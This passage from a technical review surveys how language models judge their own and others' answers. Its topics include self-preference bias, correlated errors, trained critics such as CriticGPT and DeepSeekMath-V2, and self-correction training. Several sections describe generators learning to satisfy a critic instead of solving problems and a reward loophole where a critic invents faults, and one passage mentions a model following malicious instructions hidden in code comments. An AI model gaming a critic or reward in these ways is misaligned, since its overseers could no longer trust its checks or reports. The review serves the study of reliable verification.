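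Suppose a critic accepts 95% of correct answers from both generators and catches wrong ones at those two rates. If the weak generator starts at 40% accuracy, filtering raises it to 66%. If the strong one starts at 80%, filtering raises it only to 82%. In the experiments, with GPT-4o as the critic on fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering reduced Gemma 2 27B's lead over Gemma 2 9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

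A better critic didn't always help. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers too, but on hard mathematics problems their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, levelled off at around 65%. Using GPT-4o instead of Qwen2.5-7B as the critic helped little on very easy problems, on very hard ones, or on answers from strong generators. Zhou and colleagues also report that reasoning models were better critics when they reasoned for longer, but errors by strong generators were still harder for them to detect.

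## Why models accept their own wrong answers, and when another model helps

A model that judges its own draft might accept mistakes for three reasons. It may still lack the knowledge it needed to avoid them. It may favour text that resembles its own writing. Or it may be more lenient because the draft appears in its own turn of the conversation instead of in a user message. The remedy depends on the cause. Moving the draft to a fresh context changes its position in the conversation without needing a second model, but it can't supply missing knowledge.

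### Self, same-family and cross-family checking

Lu and colleagues ran the widest comparison of self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks. Each critic read a problem and an answer, reasoned in writing and returned "correct" or "incorrect". The answer came from the critic itself, another model in its family (such as a larger Qwen3 model), or a model from a different family. They compared the three cases by verifier gain, which is the critic's precision minus the generator's accuracy.

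Self-checking gave the smallest gains, and checking by a model from another family gave the largest. Among the 21 post-trained models, better problem solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Part of this pattern may come from how hard the mistakes are to catch rather than from self-checking itself. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch. When a model checks itself, a stronger critic always judges a stronger generator, whereas in the cross-family tests, weak and strong critics judged much the same mix of generators.

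Lu and colleagues also found that critics accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, both within and across model families. To measure similarity, they converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared two models' embeddings for the same problems. This analysis left out self-checks, so models recognising their own output can't explain the result. But the measure can't show whether two models' solutions are similar because they share a style or because they share mistakes.

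The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problems. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases are only a rough sign of checking, and four families are too few to establish a cause. Still, earlier checking would help explain why these results differ from those of *Mind the Gap*, which found that the relative benefit of self-checking grew with training compute. That paper tested older base models, and Lu and colleagues found larger gains from self-checking in the older families they tested.

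Gains also differed by task. They were larger for school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT (finding true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions). They were smaller for commonsense, science and general knowledge questions, and for matrix multiplication, where checking a result is no easier than computing it. Self-checking gave little gain on any of the nine tasks, even those with answers that are easy to check. All the models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest current systems.

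### When the critic lacks the same knowledge

Hiding a model's first answer from it isolates this cause. When the model solves the question again in a fresh context, neither the wording of the first answer nor its place in the conversation can affect the result. Jin and colleagues ran this test with six open models and 1,503 wrong answers to questions about medical images. The new answer was correct in 8.3% of cases, and in 75.7% it repeated the original error or was compatible with it.

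Solving the question again was therefore a poor check. A critic that accepted a draft whenever a fresh solution agreed with it accepted about 90% of wrong answers, compared with 73% for an ordinary self-check. Marking the relevant part of the image, using the dataset's annotations, didn't reliably help critics tell right answers from wrong ones.

Supplying the missing fact helped in a small experiment with 40 images. Five models judged claims such as whether a marked structure lay left or right of the middle. They were correct in 48% of attempts without extra information, and in 57% when given the coordinate they needed, such as the structure's horizontal position for a left-right claim. When given an equally accurate but irrelevant coordinate, they were correct in 44%.

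A model can sometimes obtain the missing observation itself if the question is narrow enough. Jin and colleagues built this into a method called MirageCheck, which rechecks drafts that the critic has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the draft. It then turns any disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
2. In a fresh context, the model sees only the image and that question, and writes down what it observes.
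3. Another call decides which answer the observation supports. The system keeps the draft only if the observation supports it.

The false acceptance rate fell from 73% to 40%, but the share of correct answers that the critic accepted also fell, from about 84% to 62% (calculated from the reported averages). Much of the improvement therefore came from rejecting more answers, both correct and incorrect, though the critic also became somewhat better at telling them apart.

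Even when a model repeats its error in a second solution, favouritism could also contribute to its accepting the wrong answer. Jin and colleagues had all six models judge 20,394 wrong answers from all six, in fresh contexts and without naming the source. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, even after a statistical adjustment for how lenient each critic was and how convincing each generator's mistakes were. The odds of acceptance (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. A critic that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

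In a further test with 1,200 answers, half of them correct, models accepted their own answers more often than others' by 17.6 points when the answers were wrong and by 10.5 points when they were right. A general preference for their own work should affect right and wrong answers equally, so the difference of 7.09 points suggests that something specific to errors, such as a shared blind spot, adds to any such preference. However, this average came from three of the six models. The difference was close to zero or negative for the other three, and the uncertainty for each model was large.

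### When the critic favours text like its own

A model's preference for its own text is easier to study on tasks without a single right answer, because missing knowledge matters less. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose between two summaries of a news article, one written by the model itself and the other by another model or a person. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, even though the prompt didn't identify the source. When asked which summary was its own, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time.

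Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognition contributes to a model's preference for its own summaries by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well each recognised them. The preference rose and fell with recognition, roughly along a straight line. This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of recognition, but it isn't conclusive, because models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels, fell on the same line. Training may therefore have changed both measures for another reason, such as by making the models more confident in any choice between two texts. The researchers also say that the correlation doesn't prove a causal link.

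A model may also prefer its own text because it is familiar, even if the model doesn't recognize it as its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' choices with human choices on a dataset of 33,000 chatbot conversations. When people preferred GPT-4's reply over another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's reply, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. They measure bias as the difference between these rates, which is 52 percentage points.

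They then looked at perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text probable. Most of the models tested favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did. To isolate the effect of familiarity, they held the difference in perplexity constant and varied who wrote the reply. Most models then chose their own replies about as often as replies by others. This suggests that a model favours its own text mainly because the text is familiar, and would favour equally familiar text from elsewhere just as much. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't run this comparison on GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, because they didn't have its perplexity values.

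Familiarity is a particular problem when a critic checks for mistakes. A generator's most common wrong answer is one to which the model assigns high probability, so it will also be familiar to a critic with the same weights.

Later results suggest that familiarity explains only part of the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges that graded outputs against a list of criteria. It divided the outputs into four groups by perplexity and compared outputs within the most familiar group. On a measure where 1 means no preference, self-preference in that group was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. Self-preference was also stronger when the judge correctly identified an output as its own, which fits the recognition account better.

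### When the draft is in the critic's own turn

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of user turns and model turns. Moving the same text from one kind of turn to the other isolates the effect of its position. Tsui did this with inserted mistakes in *Self-Correction Bench*. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Self-Attribution Bias* when a model explicitly rates its own work.

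In their code-correctness test, a model wrote patches for real software problems and rated each patch for correctness. The project's own tests determined which patches worked. The model gave its ratings in one of three settings:

- in a fresh context, where the patch appeared in the user's message
- in the next turn, after a user's follow-up question about the patch
- in the same turn in which it wrote the patch

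The ratings were scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ratings give 1, and random ratings give 0.5 on average. For example, if two working patches get 9 and 7 and two faulty ones get 8 and 3, the working patch has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Raising all four ratings by one point would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same. Raising only the faulty patch rated 3 to a 7 would tie it with the second working patch and lower the AUROC to 0.63.

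In a fresh context, the model rated its good patches above its faulty ones in about 99% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn, mainly because the faulty patches got higher ratings. Neither missing knowledge nor a preference for its own style can explain the drop, because the model told its own good and bad patches apart almost perfectly in a fresh context. However, an AUROC of 0.99 is unusually high for code review, so these patches may have been easier to judge than most.

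When the patches came from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when they appeared in the rating model's own turn, so position alone wasn't enough to cause the loss. A developer who tests a critic on a fixed set of other models' work could therefore miss the problem. The paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the model that gave these ratings, while a caption names GPT-5, but the paper reports similar bias across ten models.

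Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In a separate test, models rated the security risk of insecure code in a fresh context. The prompt attributed the code to the model itself, attributed it to another model or gave no source. A given model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten across these prompts. Placing the code in the model's own turn lowered the ratings much more.

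Labels do matter in some settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested judges on selections whose format removed stylistic clues to the author. Judges gave their own selections an average score of 5.16 when the label was true and 4.60 when it falsely named another source. They gave other models' selections 5.09 with a false "self" label and 4.52 with a true label. The label changed the score by more than half a point, while the real author made almost no difference. Panickssery and colleagues also found that swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of their two news datasets, but not on the other. Labels may influence a critic more when the standard is vague than when the critic is looking for a definite security flaw, but no study here tests this directly.

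The position effect can be large. In one of Khullar and colleagues' settings, a model wrote a patch after following malicious instructions hidden in code comments. It was five times as likely to approve the patch when the patch was in the model's own turn. Moving the draft to a fresh context consistently reduced the bias, but a larger reasoning budget didn't. A fresh context takes more compute than a follow-up question in the same conversation, because the system has to process the draft again instead of reusing its earlier work.

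### Why the effect depends on the task

Revision loops can make self-preference worse. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that models from six families favoured their own output, and that repeatedly assessing and revising their answers amplified this bias. Revision made the text more fluent, but didn't necessarily improve translations or add more of the required concepts. Larger models were more resistant to the bias, and outside feedback reduced it considerably.

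Jin and colleagues found that errors persisted similarly with medical images. Over five rounds of self-checking and revision, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the critic's approval. The models corrected no more than 6% of them. We would expect this from the earlier results, since a critic that accepts a mistake doesn't prompt the generator to change it.

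Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign of this bias in a test of simpler revisions. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a particular word. When a model's draft broke one of these instructions, they found an edit that the program confirmed would fix it. They then offered the edit to the model that wrote the draft, in its original conversation, and to a different model in a new conversation.

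Across 85 drafts from four mid-tier models, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of these valid fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. This 5.1-point difference is the opposite of what self-preference would produce, and it is small enough to be chance. Guey and Bougault say they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. Their comparison also mixes authorship with how strict each model is, so a strict comparison model can hide a model's reluctance to accept corrections to its own draft. For example, the comparison models rejected 43.6% of the fixes to Llama's drafts but only 8.8% of the fixes to GPT-4o mini's.

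These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A summary or a chat reply has no exact standard, so a critic's preference for familiar text can decide the verdict. A medical question has a right answer, but the critic may not know enough to spot the error. In Guey and Bougault's test, someone had already found the flaw and supplied a repair, and the model only had to decide whether the edit was an improvement, so taste and missing knowledge could have little effect on its decision.

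The draft was still in the author's own turn, however, so the effect that Khullar and colleagues found could have appeared. It may have been absent because a specific edit draws the model's attention to the flaw, whereas a request for a rating leaves the model to find it. Models also tend to go along with users' suggestions, which would make an author more willing to accept an edit. These studies didn't test either explanation directly, and their use of different models may also explain some of the contrast.

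### Different models can share a wrong answer

Using a different model as the critic removes any bias the generator may have toward its own text, but the second model may still make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on public leaderboards and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. On the HELM leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to a summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). If a question has three equally tempting wrong options, independent errors would match only a third of the time.

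Agreement was especially high between related models and between accurate ones. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 also gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Choosing a critic from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

A critic's ability can matter more than how much its errors differ from the generator's. Suppose a generator gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the critic accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If the critic would also get 20 of those 40 wrong, and would choose the same wrong answer as the generator on 60% of those 20, it accepts 12 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 30%. If the two models chose independently and at random among three wrong options, the critic would accept about seven. A stronger critic that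 would get only five of the 40 wrong accepts just three, even if the agreement rate stays at 60%.

Shared errors also weaken a vote among different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Giving weaker models equal votes probably lowered accuracy too. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

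### Whether a second reviewer finds different mistakes

A critic can help without being more accurate overall if it finds mistakes that the first critic misses. Song tested this on ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model then inserted five errors into each, 150 in total. Claude and models from two other developers looked for the errors, and a program compared their findings with the list of planted errors.

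In the main comparison, one review by Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude found 64 between them (42.7%). In all four reviews, the model received the same specified prompt and only the text, without the original request.

This doesn't establish that the benefit came from using a different model, because GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. A weaker outside reviewer offered no advantage either. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 24.0%, compared with 28.6% for a single review by Claude in a fresh session. F1 here combines the share of planted errors found with the share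 of findings that matched a planted error.

The measurements also have serious weaknesses. Song is the sole author and reused data from his earlier preprints, which haven't been peer reviewed. He excluded 14 failed calls. He also excluded a full run of 30 Claude reviews after finding that the script that wrote the files contained copies of most of the results. The remaining Claude records lack the raw output needed to verify them. Nobody checked the matching program by hand, and it could credit a finding for naming the right line even if it described a different problem.

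The language of the reviews may have favoured the mixed pair. The program looked for keywords that each review shared with a list of errors written in Korean. Most of the other reviews were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. However, Claude found 56 errors in that run, compared with 37 and 29 in the later runs, so choosing the first run didn't put Claude at a disadvantage.

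Claude's reviews in a fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than its reviews in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This may not conflict with Khullar and colleagues' findings, because the prompt Song specified put the text in a new user message even in the original conversation. Claude therefore wasn't judging a draft in its own turn. The errors were also planted, rather than ordinary mistakes Claude had made while writing.

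To test the effect on naturally occurring mistakes, Song reanalysed published reviews of answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus added only 0.5 percentage points to the share of faulty answers caught, which could again be due to chance. This is a limited test of the main result because the models dated from early 2024 and the two same-model reviews used different prompts. Still, it suggests that the 14-point gain on planted errors may be a poor estimate of the gain on real ones.

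How much another model helped also seemed to depend on the material. On the tutorials, every outside reviewer beat every same-model review, with F1 scores of 30% to 42% compared with 17% to 25%. But on programs, Claude in a fresh session scored highest, at 40.7%, because it raised fewer false alarms. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 raised the share of planted errors found by only 1.3 points, to 58.0%.

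## Training a model to be a better critic

Most of the critics described so far were ordinary models prompted to give a judgement. Changing the prompt mostly reduces one kind of mistake but increases another, so a developer who wants fewer of both usually has to train the critic. Finding something to train it on is difficult because, although a program can check a final answer against the true one, no simple program can check whether a written critique has found the real fault.

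### Critiques written for people

In early work from 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to imitate critiques that people had written. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see the models' critiques than when they worked alone.

The same study tested whether the models could detect flaws that they left out of their critiques. A model wrote two answers, and the researchers chose between them using either the model's score for "contains flaws" or a person's judgement of how valid and serious the model's critiques of each answer were. On summaries and 3SAT problems, choosing by score gave better answers, even though a person helped with the critique method. This suggests that the model had information about flaws that was missing from its critiques, and on summaries the gap was no smaller in larger models. On addition and a reading test, choosing by critique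 worked better. The score may also have had an unfair advantage on summaries, because a model could recognise the writing style of an annotator whose summaries tended to be poor.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) described CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what a good critique had to mention. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well under that reward model. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

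On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining. They generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest

reward model's score + weight × number of passages criticised

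A larger weight favours longer critiques, which identify more bugs but also contain more false claims. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and left in fewer invented ones, but a revision loop has no person to remove the false claims.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The trained critics of 2021 returned only a number. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained critics to check a solution in writing and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution was correct. The score is the probability of "Yes" after the written check. Since one check may contain mistakes, they averaged the scores from multiple checks, usually 32.

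In one problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 for Netflix, and Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each but come with a 20% discount as a bundle. The draft overlooked the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 and concluded that Tim saves $42. A critic that returned a bare score rated this answer 0.999. The reasoning critic recalculated the bundle as 80% of $20, or $16, and its average score for the draft was 0.0015. (Tim saves $34.)

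A critic that writes out its reasoning before scoring a draft can redo a doubtful step, while one that gives only a score has no room for intermediate calculations. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 critic that reasoned first raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among drafts by Gemini 1.0 Pro. It outperformed a critic that gave only scores to the same drafts, though each of its checks took more computation.

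In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured more directly how much the reasoning contributes. They trained Llama 3 70B to analyse each step of a solution, then trained versions that left out parts of the analysis. On MATH-500, 72.2% of the full critic's verdicts were right, compared with 63.8% when the critic only labelled each step and 63.0% when it gave one label for the whole solution.

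Both groups had to get thousands of written critiques without paying people to write them. A critic that guesses will give the right verdict half the time, so keeping every critique with the right verdict doesn't work well. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed a model a correct solution while it wrote the training critiques, then removed that solution from the prompt when they trained the critic. Zheng and colleagues kept a critique of a wrong draft only if a revision starting from the step it marked as wrong reached the right answer. People checked a sample of these critiques and found that about 85% correctly identified and explained the first error.

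### Training a model to correct itself

Training a model to imitate its own successful corrections may not be enough to make it good at correcting itself. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems. The model answered, read a prompt that there might be an error in its solution, and answered again. The last two columns of the table give shares of all problems.

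| Training examples | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with separate right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

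Training on successful corrections alone made the model change more right answers to wrong ones, since every example showed an answer that needed changing. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right prevented most of these errors, but it also prevented most corrections of wrong answers. In the last row, the second attempt never changed whether an answer was right. The trained models often just copied their first answer.

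A model can easily learn from such data to copy its first answer, because the second answer usually shares most of its text with the first. Ordinary reinforcement learning allows a similar shortcut. If the reward depends on the final answer, a model can earn it by improving its first attempt and then repeating it.

The training examples also went out of date, because they contained the original model's mistakes and training changed which mistakes the model made. As training continued, the model got better at correcting the old mistakes and worse at correcting its new ones.

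Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has the model practise on its own fresh attempts and uses two stages to prevent copying:

1. Training rewards the second answer for being right and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. Improving the first answer and repeating it is therefore no longer an easy way to earn the reward.
2. Training then rewards both answers, with a bonus for progress from the first to the second. A correction earns the bonus, and a copy doesn't.

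After this training, the model's second attempt at MATH problems was 4.4 points more accurate than its first, whereas the original model's second attempt was 11.2 points less accurate. Nearly all of this 15.6-point difference came from leaving right answers alone, because the model had become much better at recognising them but still had trouble finding errors. It changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%, and the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points.

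SCoRe needs the correct answer to every training problem, but not when the model is in use. It therefore can't be used to train on proofs, which may have no final answer to compare and are judged by their reasoning.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to grade proofs and used its grades to train a generator. They first had a model write proofs for 17,503 competition problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one.

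The critic reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. Its initial reward depended on how close its score s′ was to the expert's score s:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This formula has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, a critic that invents a fault and gives a score of 0 earns the full reward. To close it, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the critiques themselves, and used the ratings to train a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Its rating, R_meta, became another factor in the critic's reward:

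R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier supplied the training signal and measured this improvement, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

The researchers then used the critic to train a generator. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct, even when the separate critic easily found flaws. It could, however, repair flaws that the critic pointed out.

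They therefore rewarded the generator for both parts of its response. With R_Y for the critic's score of the proof and R_Z for the quality of the self-assessment, the reward was

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = R_score × R_meta

Here R_score compares the generator's score for its own proof with the critic's. The table gives the reward for several cases, assuming the format is right and R_meta is 1.

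| Critic's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that writes a flawed proof gets no reward for calling it correct, some reward for admitting the flaw, and more for finding and repairing the flaw before it answers. The formula therefore encourages checking as well as honesty.

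As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the critic needed new examples. Shao and colleagues had the critic check each new proof many times and the meta-verifier review every reported fault. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score held up, the proof was labelled with that score. If no reported fault held up, the proof was labelled 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

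The final model both wrote and checked the contest proofs. For each problem, it started by writing 64 proofs and checking each one 64 times. In each round, the system selected the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight critiques, preferring critiques that reported faults. The model then wrote a revised proof for each pair, or 512 per round. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Running all 16 rounds on a problem would produce 8,192 revised proofs and, if each were checked 64 times, more than half a million critiques.

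Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both were gold-medal results. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

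These results are strong evidence that a trained model can usefully check its own proofs, because independent experts, rather than the critic, determined the final grades. They don't show how much of the success came from training and how much from the very large search.

### Learning from the reference solution

DeepSeek needed experts to grade proofs and critiques. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used reference solutions instead. A model that can't find the flaw in a draft can often find it by comparing the draft with a correct solution. So they used the same model, Qwen3-8B, as both teacher and student. Both received the problem and the draft, but only the teacher received the reference solution. The student wrote a critique, and training moved its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. Training also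 rewarded the right verdict. After training, the critic worked without a reference solution.

They tested it in a loop of up to 20 rounds on problems that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved. The table shows the results for science questions; "hardest" means the model failed every initial attempt.

| Method | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no critic | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained critic | 2.1% | 11.4% |
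| Qwen3-8B, trained critic | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, no critic | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The gains in mathematics were smaller. On the hard set, the loop reached 27.4% with the trained critic and 20.6% with the untrained one.

Of the simpler training methods, rewarding only the verdict helped marginally, and having the student imitate the teacher's critiques didn't help at all. The researchers think imitation failed because the student never learned to continue from its own text, a problem similar to that of the out-of-date examples in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. Adding a meta-verifier also had little effect, but the researchers had to use GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier. Shao and colleagues had measured the meta-verifier's effect on the critiques, not on the contest results, so the two findings may not conflict.

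Another experiment used an oracle to decide when to reject a draft and varied only the text that accompanied the rejection. On hard mathematics problems, the solve rate was 5.2 percentage points higher with the untrained model's critiques than with a bare message that the solution appeared to be wrong. The trained critic's text raised it by another 3.2 points. The content of a critique can therefore matter even when the verdict is perfect, as it did in Blocksworld and program repair.

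Trained critiques also changed how revising a draft compared with starting again. With the same computing budget, revising worked better than choosing among fresh drafts for the original Qwen3-8B generator. It worked worse for a generator that had been trained with reinforcement learning only to get its first answer right, and never to use criticism.

### Judging as practice for solving

Training a model to judge answers can also make it better at producing them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. They rewarded one version for solving mathematics problems and the other only for judging whether its own answers were right, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch. The table shows average problem-solving accuracy on six benchmarks and average solution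 length in tokens.

| Parameters | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Length, trained to solve | Length, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained only to judge solved about as many problems and wrote much less. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models check their work when something looks wrong and skip unnecessary checks. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the smallest and largest models their best averages, 22.7% and 40.3%. The middle-sized model averaged 29.4%, about the same as when it was trained only to judge.

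They also report that the reverse doesn't hold, meaning that training to solve doesn't improve judging. When the models judged another model's solutions, training to solve left the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at 46% and lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's from 60% to 55%. But it raised the largest model's from 64.5% to 68.8%, close to the 69.5% it reached after training to judge. The asymmetry may therefore be limited to very small models.

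Two other experiments support the idea that learning to judge answers helps a model solve problems. In Zheng and colleagues' study, training Llama 3 70B on critiques and revisions raised the accuracy of its first drafts on MATH-500 from 50.4% to 57.6%, while training it on GPT-4 Turbo's solutions lowered that accuracy to 48.0%. Wu and Raghunathan took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it inside the loop, with their critic's feedback. The accuracy of its first drafts on hard problems, written without the critic, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, while more of the ordinary training gave no improvement.

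### What training can spoil

A generator trained against a critic may learn to satisfy the critic instead of solving the problem. Suppose the generator writes 100 proofs, 20 of them correct, and the critic accepts those 20 along with 10 flawed ones. All 30 get the same reward. If flawed proofs that the critic accepts are easier to write than correct ones, training can make them more common while the average reward rises.

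Something similar happens within a revision loop, even without training. Wu and Raghunathan found that with an untrained critic, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. The loop keeps revising until the critic finds no errors, so it tends to leave mistakes that the critic misses. Their trained critic was less prone to this, and its precision was three to five times that of the untrained critic at the same share of accepted solutions. When they trained the generator, they used the critic only for feedback and based the reward solely on whether the answer matched the true one.

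DeepSeekMath-V2 had no true answers to rely on. Retraining the critic on the generator's latest proofs helps, but if every check misses the same flaw, the automatic procedure labels the proof as correct and the critic learns from that wrong label. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, which suggests that such errors were uncommon on competition problems.

Training can also produce a critic that rejects too much. An early version of Zheng and colleagues' critic, trained only on GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, caught 93.7% of wrong drafts on MATH-500. It also rejected roughly half of the correct ones (estimated from the reported figures), and revision lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 41.2%. It still had the highest F1 score of the seven versions they compared, because F1 does not count the correct drafts a critic accepts. The final version caught fewer wrong drafts,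 73.7%, but rejected under a third of correct ones, and revision left accuracy almost unchanged, at 57.8% compared with 57.6%. Chen and colleagues trained their critic on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the training data did not favour either verdict.

Skill at criticism transfers unevenly to new subjects. Zheng and colleagues trained one model on school maths problems (GSM8K) and another on competition maths problems (MATH), then tested both on standardised exams (AGIEval), general knowledge (StrategyQA) and programming (HumanEval).

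| Test | Untrained model | Trained on GSM8K, before → after revision | Trained on MATH, before → after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 56.6% | 54.7% → 55.6% | 59.8% → 63.7% |
| StrategyQA | 76.2% | 77.5% → 78.8% | 78.0% → 80.1% |
| HumanEval | 76.2% | 77.4% → 78.1% | 84.1% → 84.8% |

Revision never reduced accuracy here, but on AGIEval the model trained on school problems still scored below the untrained one. On HumanEval, revision fixed a net of about one program in 164, so most of the improvement came from better first drafts.

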